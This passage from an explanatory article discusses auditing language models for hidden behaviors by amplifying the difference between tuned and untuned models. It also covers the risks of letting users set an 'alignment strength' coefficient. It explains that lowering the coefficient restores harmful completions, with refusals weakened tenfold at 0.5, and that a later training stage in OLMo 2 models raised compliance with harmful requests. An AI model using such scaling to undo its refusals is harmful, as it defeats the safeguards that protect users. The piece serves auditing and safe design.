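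A developer could let approved auditors query both models through a controlled service, since amplification needs the models' next-token probabilities but not their weights. Auditors may not always need the untuned model, because the amplification method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also works by comparing the tuned model with a reference that has a safety prompt. However, a prompted reference can't show what a particular training stage changed.

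### Letting users set the strength

Liu and colleagues present being able to adjust alignment strength for each user or task as an advantage of their method. This is useful because a novelist and a children's tutoring service may need different amounts of caution, and some people would welcome the bluntness that Anthropic saw in its amplified model.

One coefficient scales everything the training stage changed, so a user who lowers it to get a less formal tone also weakens refusals. In the Zephyr example, a low coefficient turned a warning into a partial answer. The effect can be large even when the coefficient is between 0 and 1. If safety training cut the probability of a harmful opening from 1% to 0.01%, a coefficient of 0.5 brings it back to about 0.1%, ten times the tuned model's rate.

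A minimum of λ = 1 would prevent that, but higher values aren't necessarily safer. In all three OLMo 2 models that Goodfire examined (1B, 7B and 32B), a later training stage made the models comply with some harmful requests more often. Raising λ for that stage could make the model less safe, so labeling the setting "alignment strength" would mislead users.

A safer design keeps safety training at full strength and lets users scale only a later stage that teaches style. The untuned model in the rule is then the safety-trained model, so λ = 0 leaves its safeguards in place. This design still needs testing, because the OLMo results show that a stage with another purpose can change refusals too. Before offering the setting, a developer should measure harmful replies and unnecessary refusals over the whole permitted range of λ, and enforce the limits on the server, where users can't override them.
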